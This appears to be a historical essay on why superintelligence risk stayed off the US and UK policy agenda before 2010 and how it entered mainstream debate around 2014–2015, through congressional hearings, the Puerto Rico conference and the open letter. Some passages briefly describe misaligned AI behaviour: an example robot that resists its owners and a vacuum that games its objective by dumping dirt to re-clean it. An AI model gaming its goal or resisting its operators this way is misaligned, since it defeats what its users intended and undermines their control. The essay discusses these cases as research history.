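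Sherman had a better opportunity on 9 April 2003, at the House Science Committee's hearing on nanotechnology. The committee's staff had summarised Joy's essay in a background paper, adding that many experts considered it science fiction. According to the committee's transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the chairman asked all four witnesses for the most serious legitimate concern, and none named machine intelligence. Kurzweil named devices that copy themselves. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, named the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment, and the political scientist Langdon Winner named irreversible harm. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, supported Colvin's request for more research on particles.

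Sherman used his five minutes to ask each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. He advised them to choose a number so large that no one could hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin said 45, Peterson said 25 to 30, and Winner said, "I hope never." Winner thought the public would be deeply distressed to learn that scientists were working towards a successor to the human species, and asked why public money should pay for it. Kurzweil replied that people would enhance their own species instead. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up. The next member asked about genetically modified food.

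Three of the four witnesses had given Congress a date within 45 years for superhuman intelligence. Sherman had asked for a number on the spot, so their answers were less firm than they look. Colvin said later in the hearing that such things were too distant to study accurately. She wanted the research money to go to particles already in use, since a scandal over those could ruin the field.

Winner also attacked Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, pointing out that these stay inside computer systems, whereas the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the natural world. In a blog post, Winner (2003) wrote that he had been the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology ahead of other national needs.

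Colvin wanted about 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget spent on research into the technology's effects on society, and Kurzweil suggested a share similar to the 3 to 5 per cent that the Human Genome Project had spent on ethics. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas, tried to write 5 per cent into the bill. The committee voted this down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Five per cent of the sums Congress later authorised would have been about $46 million a year, about 70 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010. Most of that money would surely have gone to subjects other than superintelligence, but even a small part would have paid for more work on superintelligence than anyone was doing.

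Sherman was not sure that the danger would come from computers. He told The Hill that computer engineers might never manage to make a machine "self-aware and ambitious", whereas genetic engineers start with living material that already is. The chess robot that Omohundro described five years later would resist its owners without having either trait. Sherman also asked whether people would play soccer with a 900-pound creature that had two brains and four hands. The image made his concern memorable, but also hard to take seriously.

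### Superhuman AI in an act of Congress

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003. The act requires federal officials to make sure that researchers consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns". One of its two examples is the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The study's required subjects included AI and machines that copy themselves.

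The staff's April summary of the House bill mentioned societal and ethical concerns but not AI, so someone probably added the clause later that year. Sherman is the obvious candidate, though the Act does not record who added it.

The clause was weak. Officials only had to ensure that people considered superhuman AI, and Congress gave them no separate money for it. The clause also covered AI only as a product of nanotechnology, so it would not have applied if a programmer had found a way to make a machine improve itself using computers already on sale. It was still in force in the U.S. Code (2018), fifteen years later.

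### The congressional study of March 2007

The Joint Economic Committee advises both houses of Congress on the economy but cannot write laws. In March 2007, Jim Saxton of New Jersey issued a study by Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist on the committee's staff. Saxton was the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, so he did not control the committee's agenda.

In the study, the Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), Kennedy divided the technology's development into stages. He took four of them from Mihail Roco, who had helped to lead federal nanotechnology policy. They run from stain-resistant cloth and clear sunscreen in 2000–2005 to devices built molecule by molecule in 2015–2020. Kennedy then added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". Citing Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, he listed three assumptions behind predictions of it:

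- Material demand and competition will keep pushing technology forward.
- AI will reach a point where it speeds up science, and machines will make discoveries too complex for humans.
- Technology can solve most of today's problems, including scarcity, disease and environmental damage, and if people cannot find the solutions, their computers will.

The assumption about AI is close to Good's argument. The one about solving today's problems is a hope about what the singularity would bring, and a singularity could happen even if those problems remained. Kennedy also wrote, wrongly, that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate is "almost infinite". Something that doubles every year becomes enormous, but its doubling time stays the same. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the doublings come faster and faster, as they did in Yudkowsky's calculation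 of 1998. Kennedy's version makes the singularity look like the automatic result of existing trends, when it depends on a disputed claim about machines that improve machines.

Kennedy did not say whether he believed in the singularity, but he answered Joy's fear of a superior intelligence that "may not act solely in our interest". He thought Joy was probably right about where technology was heading, but much less likely to be right about the harm it would do. He argued that the benefits of technology had vastly outweighed its dangers in the past, and that society had eventually learned to manage even the worst of them. He also saw no way to avoid the danger Joy feared without giving up the benefits of automation.

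Kennedy came close to accepting that superior machines were coming, but he was not worried. He wrote that society can remove harmful products fairly quickly. That may be true of a toxic sunscreen, but his argument, like Nordmann's advice to wait for a real problem, assumes that people will still be able to correct the first harm.

None of Kennedy's recommendations concerns AI. He wanted products containing nanomaterials to be labelled and companies to be required to give their safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration. He also wanted to make it easier for companies to do safety research together and to increase public funding for research on health effects. He reported "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to humanity's existence, and said they mainly discussed the health effects of particles and how to involve the public. More than three years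 had passed since Congress ordered the nanotechnology programme to consider superhuman AI, so his account is good evidence that the clause had had very little effect.

Supporters of nanotechnology welcomed the study. A post signed Christine on the website of Peterson's Foresight Institute quoted the study's passage on the singularity with approval. The post's only hint of criticism was a remark about "the Republican angle" near the end of the study, where Kennedy told policymakers not to imagine that politics could guide the future better than the market.

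### Robot rights in Britain

In December 2006 the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre published a set of short papers about the next fifty years. The management consultancy Outsights, the polling company Ipsos MORI and an American research group, the Institute for the Future, had compiled them. The BBC counted 246 papers, in a passage copied to the technology site Slashdot (Karrde712, 2006, *Robots Could Some Day Demand Legal Rights*). The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* gives 270. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the papers looked at "what events may surprise us".

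One paper, "Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?", got the headlines. It suggested that people might one day call for intelligent robots to have human rights. States would then owe robots income support, housing and possibly "robo-healthcare", and robots would vote, pay taxes and do military service.

In *The Rights of Robot*, a critical blog post, the roboticist Winfield (2007) wrote that the paper was just over 700 words long. The paper gave the idea one star out of three for likelihood and put it 21 to 50 or more years away. Winfield asked whether this was really a government report or a script from the cartoon series *Futurama*. He accepted that robots might eventually have rights, but thought the chance of it within fifty years was negligible because the robots of the time were about as intelligent as insects.

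He objected to the paper's timing, but it also had a gap that would have mattered even if its dates were right. The paper assumed that machines would become intelligent enough to claim rights and discussed what people would owe them. It does not seem to have considered whether people would still be able to grant or refuse anything. A Slashdot reader came closer to that question by pointing out that a program can copy itself, so a machine with a vote could make trillions of voters before the next election. Most of the other readers made jokes, including one about two civil servants hiring futurists to use up a budget before they lost it.

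King's office looked fifty years ahead, but its work drew a week of jokes about robots on benefits, which gave officials little reason to raise intelligent machines again. Other officials who took up robot ethics kept to near-term machines, as South Korea did in the robot charter it planned in 2007.

### Sherman's hearing of June 2008

By 2007 the Democrats had a majority in the House, and Sherman chaired a subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. That December he gave a speech titled *Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species* to a healthcare technology conference (Sherman, 2007). The following June he held a hearing on the international control of technologies that modify human beings.

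Sherman's written statement in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008) is one of the clearest official warnings from before 2010. He called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. Without naming Good, he also gave the core of Good's argument, that more intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones in "a positive feedback loop". Albert Einstein had told President Roosevelt in August 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, and six years later there was one. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took about another 25 years. Sherman thought the world had more than six years this time, but feared it would waste them.

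Sherman then had to tell the hearing that supercomputers were "just outside the scope". His subcommittee had invited four witnesses to talk about genetics and other biotechnology, so the clearest warning about machines came at a hearing on another subject. In his statement, Sherman asked critics not to substitute "cheap derision" for argument. He also admitted that no voter at a town hall had ever asked him or his colleagues whether they were spending enough time on the issue.

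### What it takes to get on the agenda

Officials can give serious attention to only a few problems at a time, and this short list is the policy agenda. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, is an influential account of how subjects get onto the agenda, based largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon argued that three things must come together. People in government must recognise a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal ready, and there must be a political opening, such as a new government, a change in the public mood or a bill that has to pass. Openings are usually short, so someone must be ready with a proposal already linked to a problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

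Officials usually recognise a problem because a statistic gets worse, a disaster happens or an existing programme goes wrong. Superintelligence had produced none of these. Kurzweil had charts of computing power, but rising computing power looked like good news, and most AI researchers said superhuman machines were a long way off. Sherman's comparison with 1939 is weakest on this point, because when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, physicists had already split uranium atoms in the laboratory, and others could repeat the experiment. In 2008 nobody could show a member of Congress a machine that had improved itself even slightly in the way Good described.

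The few proposals were hard to act on. Hardly anyone supported Joy's call for relinquishment. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was a research project that no official could easily assess. One of Sherman's witnesses suggested a treaty on genetic technology modelled on the nuclear one, but Edward Royce, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, thought agreement would be harder to reach than it had been on nuclear weapons and enforcement might be impossible. A treaty on AI would have been harder still to enforce, because inspectors can find a reactor more easily than a program that fits on a disk.

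Governments probably could not have written a sensible rule for superintelligent machines, since nobody knew what the machines would look like. This explains the lack of regulation better than the lack of research, because governments could have paid a few people to study the question without a treaty or a new agency. The nanotechnology law already allowed it, and a few hundred thousand dollars would have roughly doubled the research effort at the time.

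The 2003 bill was the best political opening of the period, and Sherman came closest to being a policy entrepreneur. He presented a problem, but he proposed setting aside a share of the budget to study everything that might go wrong with nanotechnology, and he lost the vote. He had no organised group behind him. The Singularity Institute was tiny, and AI researchers did not want to lobby for research on a danger they doubted. The country was also at war, and Sherman remarked at the hearing that the defence secretary was briefing many of their colleagues in another room.

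Some members also doubted that government should steer technology at all. Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the space subcommittee, feared that panels of social scientists would only create quagmires for engineers. He called bureaucracy the most effective way ever devised of turning "pure energy into solid waste". Kennedy reached the same conclusion because of his faith in the market. Officials with these views could leave superintelligence alone without forming an opinion about it.

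Kingdon's account can be made to fit almost any subject that governments neglect, because some condition for action is always missing. It is more informative when the neglected subject can be compared with a similar one that governments took up.

### What nanotechnology had

Nanotechnology was speculative too. Peterson's institute hoped for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom, and she admitted to the committee that this was controversial. Colvin said that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with the idea of self-replicating machines. Congress still authorised nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, according to The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*.

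Nanotechnology already had products, such as cosmetics containing tiny particles, and The Hill reported a National Science Foundation prediction that the world market would reach $1 trillion within about a decade. The United States also faced foreign competition. Brad Miller of North Carolina reminded the hearing of earlier evidence that the country had no clear lead, and Peterson said that China was spending the equivalent of $300 million. Bell had a nanotechnology centre in his own district, at Rice University, and mentioned it often. Members could also vote for something that already existed, because the bill would make permanent a nanotechnology programme that federal agencies were running.

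Even the dangers of nanotechnology helped its case with governments. Opposition to genetically modified food had frightened nanotechnology's supporters, and several people at the hearing wanted to avoid a similar reaction. Colvin warned that ignorance of the long-term harms "could cripple the field". People who wanted the field to succeed therefore had a selfish reason to ask for research on its risks. Such research was also possible, because scientists could expose animals to particles and observe the effects.

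The witnesses also asked for things that Congress could easily put into a bill. Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens, and the Act lists citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. Peterson wanted unbiased physicists to judge whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and Congress ordered a similar but narrower study of whether molecules could assemble themselves into materials and devices. Nobody at the hearing asked for a comparable study of whether a machine could design a better machine.

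Money alone would not have been enough. In 2001 the National Science Foundation invited researchers to propose studies of how nanotechnology would affect society. It received few proposals and funded none. The National Academy of Sciences blamed the rules, which made social scientists compete with physicists and engineers and put no social scientists on the review panel. If Congress had offered money for work on superintelligence in 2003, only a handful of people would have been ready to apply, and most of them had no university post.

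But the distant, speculative part of nanotechnology got little more government attention than superintelligence did. Congress asked for studies of self-assembly and self-replicating machines, but most of the money it authorised was for ordinary research and laboratories. By Kennedy's account, policymakers in 2007 were discussing sunscreen and asbestos-like fibres, not machines that might consume the planet. Peterson had told the committee that hopes and fears about the distant technology were "spilling over" onto the near-term one. This spillover gave people who worked on particles a reason to want the distant questions settled.

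AI also had near-term applications, such as search engines and speech recognition, as well as military contracts and laboratories in many congressional districts. Its researchers could have asked for a small share of their funding to go to long-term risks, as Colvin did for nanotechnology. But they had no public anger to calm, and they had learned from two AI winters not to mention the distant future when asking for money.

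## Testing the explanations against events after 2009

In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed an open letter alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Six years earlier, Horvitz and Selman had included nobody from either man's institute on the AAAI panel. Whatever changed between the panel and the letter is evidence about what had kept superintelligence out of mainstream debate.

Five explanations for the silence are plausible, and each suggests that a different change should have come first:

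- If the obstacle was a lack of visible progress in AI, striking technical results should have come first. Researchers, who see results before anyone else, should then have changed their minds before the public did.
- If the obstacle was dismissal by experts, leading researchers should have stopped reassuring people before public attention rose.
- If the idea sounded too much like fiction or religion, journalists should have dropped those comparisons before they took it seriously.
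- If the idea lacked respected spokesmen, attention should have jumped soon after famous people spoke, even if little else changed at the time.
- If its supporters lacked money and institutions, new institutes and large donations should have come before the attention.

This is a rough test, because the silence ended only once and a change that came first need not have caused what followed.

### Researchers begin to change their minds

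In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in which programs classify photographs, and did much better than earlier programs. Donoho traces the large shift to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to this result. He thinks other methods could have done as well with the same investment. He argues that similar contests had for decades been bringing programs up to human level at tasks such as recognising faces and fingerprints. If he is right, the change in 2012 was partly that companies noticed the progress and began to spend billions of dollars on it.

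In January 2015, Selman described the effect on researchers in a talk called "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?" at a conference in Puerto Rico. He said that in 2009 the AAAI panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he said, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

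His main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on programs that plan, search and reason, and had assumed that these programs would get descriptions of their surroundings from some other source. Once a machine could recognise objects for itself, engineers could connect it to all of that older work. Unlike a better chess program, this advance made many others more useful.

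Selman also pointed to the size of the commercial effort at Google, Facebook and Baidu. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to succeed. He took their success as support for the view that inadequate hardware had held AI back. Vinge had largely based his 1993 forecast on that view. Selman wrote that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

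Selman is a good witness because he had co-chaired the panel and could compare the two moods. He gave technical and commercial reasons on his slides and did not mention Bostrom's book or any famous person's warning. But he gave no figures, so "a good fraction" could mean a fifth of researchers or half of them. He had also helped to organise the conference, which was meant to get researchers to work on such questions. He did not say exactly when the mood changed, so some of the change may have come after the public warnings of 2014.

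Selman still had doubts about the machines, and he listed common sense among the important unknowns. One of his slides has the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" means the table. Selman also reported no consensus on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically, but a driverless car may need the same AI that guides a weapon. He thought researchers might agree more easily on safeguards, such as a separate program that monitors the main one.

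Horvitz approached Stanford University in early 2014, before any of the famous warnings, with a plan for a One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the university accepted it that June. A standing committee would appoint a panel every five years to report on how AI was affecting people and society. He said the idea grew out of the AAAI panel, which had raised more questions than a single study could easily address. Loss of control was one of eighteen topics he proposed, and he asked what research would help people understand an intelligence explosion. But he was not alarmed, and still thought delays in using AI mattered more.

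Many experts still doubted that superintelligence was coming long after the press had taken up the subject. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) advised teachers that the singularity was "likely to be a low-probability problem" compared with others such as killer robots, though one with extremely high stakes. Toby Walsh, one of the paper's six authors, had signed the open letter. So press coverage did not depend on most experts expecting superintelligence.

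### The famous warnings of 2014

In May 2014 the *Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with a Hollywood film then in cinemas and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

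They restated Good's argument, naming him and Vinge, and asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply, "OK, call us when you get here", but the scientists thought the world was treating AI more or less that way. As evidence of progress they listed driverless cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri. The progress visible to newspaper readers was in products and a television programme, and the scientists did not mention ImageNet.

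Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July. On 3 August Elon Musk, head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* that Musk also said humans were increasingly likely to be just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

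Two news reports from that week show why journalists covered Musk's remarks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (2014) says readers could easily dismiss such remarks as too much science fiction if they came from someone less prominent. East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) compares the idea to a science fiction novel, then adds that "when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens". Both reporters thought the claim sounded silly but covered it because Musk had made it, which is unusually direct evidence for the explanation about spokesmen.

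Musk went further in October, when he said that governments should begin to regulate AI and that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in answer to a question about the software he used to speak (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2014). The news site Rappler compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films.

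Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that people who linked AI with risk mostly meant risks to human existence, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to experts' public statements, since no disaster had occurred. If technical progress alone had caused the worry, it would probably have grown more steadily from 2012. However, famous people's remarks spread especially easily on Twitter, where Musk made his, so the data may exaggerate their influence.

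These people's expertise is also debatable. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls the knowledge of AI among the prestigious commentators of 2014 to 2018 "questionable", though he grants them expertise in other fields. This description fits Hawking and Musk but not Russell. If Galanos is right about most of them, the public responded more to fame than to a change of opinion among AI researchers.

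### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The conference where Selman spoke took place in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, hosted it, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped pay for it. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others had said. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) has the programme and a group photograph of about eighty people, including the three founders of DeepMind and the heads of research groups, but also Vinge, Hanson, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Vassar. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg joined the discussion.

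When the institute released its open letter on 11 January, more than 70 people had signed it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories eventually included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning. At least four members of the AAAI panel signed, among them Dietterich, who had played down the singularity in 2009 and was now AAAI's president. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter.

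The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a very mild open letter that calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so a signature is no evidence that someone feared either. The letter asked researchers to do more research, which was much easier to support than Joy's call for relinquishment.

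Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) are more explicit in the document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They write that few researchers would confidently call the chance of broadly superhuman AI negligible. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They also compare safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably not burn down. So they could accept the AAAI panel's view that radical outcomes were unlikely and still want safety research.

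They also explain the danger without a rebellious machine. In one example, someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Any engineer could see this household version of Bostrom's paperclip machine as a practical problem.

On 15 January Musk promised $10 million for the kind of research the letter recommended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. That was about fifteen times what the Singularity Institute had spent in 2010. The BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Wired*, among others, covered the letter (Galef 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). In March the American Physical Society invited Russell to speak in a session called "Artificial Intelligence: Existential Risk or Boon to Humanity" (programme entry for Russell 2015, *The Future of (Artificial)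 Intelligence*).

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation for the silence | What should have changed first | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible technical progress | Technical results, then researchers' opinions, then public attention | Image recognition improved sharply in 2012; many researchers had changed their minds by January 2015; public concern grew from late 2014 | Well supported, but does not explain why public concern grew when it did |
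| Dismissal by experts | Researchers' public reassurances | Horvitz planned his study in early 2014 and Russell gave a warning that May; many experts still had doubts in 2017 | Partly supported; a few leading researchers were enough |
| Association with fiction and religion | The comparisons journalists made | Reporters went on citing films while they covered the warnings | Mostly contradicted for fiction; unclear for religion |
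| No respected spokesmen | Famous people's statements, with attention soon afterwards | Hawking and Musk spoke between May and December 2014, and public concern grew within months | Well supported for the public, much less so for researchers |
| Little money and few institutions | New institutes and large donations | Two small institutes had existed for years with little coverage; Musk's $10 million came after the publicity | Weak as a main cause |

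The comparison with religion may have lost some of its force before 2014. Fisher and Severini (2025) write in *Making AI Inevitable* that some people who expected AI to transform society found Kurzweil's view of history too mystical and avoided the language of the singularity. Bostrom called his book *Superintelligence*, and the organisers in Puerto Rico put "intelligence explosion" on their programme. Nobody has measured whether the change in wording won over any readers. The link with fiction clearly survived. Even Cornell's own account of Selman's part in writing the letter, *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015), opens with computers taking over spaceships.

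Two earlier episodes suggest that neither visible progress in AI nor famous spokesmen were enough alone to sustain public debate about superintelligence. When Deep Blue won in 1997, no one of Hawking's fame warned of superintelligence, and newspapers mostly explained what computers still could not do. In 2000 Joy was a respected spokesman, but AI had little new to show and the debate faded. In 2014 AI was making visible progress and a group of famous people gave warnings. The comparison is imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, and Joy was less famous than Hawking and his demands went much further than the letter's.

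The causes are also hard to separate because the same people were involved in several of them. Russell was a leading expert, a public spokesman and an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge. Hawking and Tegmark were also on its advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted when their article appeared, and Musk was on it by January 2015. By then he was both the most effective spokesman and the largest donor. The institutes had little money, but they gave Bostrom time to write his book and gave famous people a cause to lend their names to. Progress in AI attracted investment, which gave reporters a reason to write about AI whether or not anyone was warning about it. The *New York Times* had begun to print more about AI in late 2009, before any of these events.

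The letter also offered a proposal that people could act on, which Kingdon thought governments need. It appeared in the same month as Musk's donation and soon after Hawking's interview, so nobody can say how much of the later attention it would have attracted on its own.

### Whether the early community caused the later debate

In 2008 Sherman said that no voter had ever asked him about the subject, but it has since reached the highest levels of government. Fisher and Severini recount that Hinton and many other experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General responded within two weeks with proposals for global governance. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which has more than 134,000 signatures. In July 2026 more than 1,000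 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development, according to the institute's August 2026 newsletter. The Associated Press reported that the heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. That month the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Axios.

Donoho argues that people interpret recent progress as a coming singularity largely because of the early community. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, he writes, "prepared the way by seeding discussion" over many years, and although intellectuals may have disagreed in private, nobody spread the opposing arguments as widely. Tracing the idea to persistent publicity rather than to evidence suits his case, because he believes that shared data, shared code and open contests explain the progress better than any singularity does.

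His claim about the critics does not fit the period before 2010 very well. For example, sceptics wrote much of *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report. For most of that period, readers could probably find the sceptics' views more easily than Yudkowsky's.

The rest of his claim has more support, at least as it concerns Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Musk was recommending a book by a former Extropian. Hawking and his co-authors named both FHI and MIRI among the few places doing serious research on the subject. Daniel Dewey, who helped write the research priorities, worked at FHI. Selman's slides include Yudkowsky's phrase "Friendly AI", though next to Russell's name. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* (2015) described the conference as another step in concerns about AI "going mainstream". The warnings of 2014 show much less sign of Kurzweil's influence, since he had mainly promised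 that people and machines would merge.

But people could also encounter the argument in other ways. In Puerto Rico, Russell quoted directly from Good's 1965 paper. In 1951, long before any such community existed, Turing had foreseen machines taking control. Some researchers would probably have begun to worry about control once machines improved, even if the Extropians had never started their mailing list.

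The community's work cannot explain the date either, since its members had been publishing their arguments since the 1990s without much sustained press attention. But their arguments and researchers were available when progress in AI made other people want them. Without the community, Musk might still have worried about AI in August 2014, but he could not have recommended Bostrom's book.
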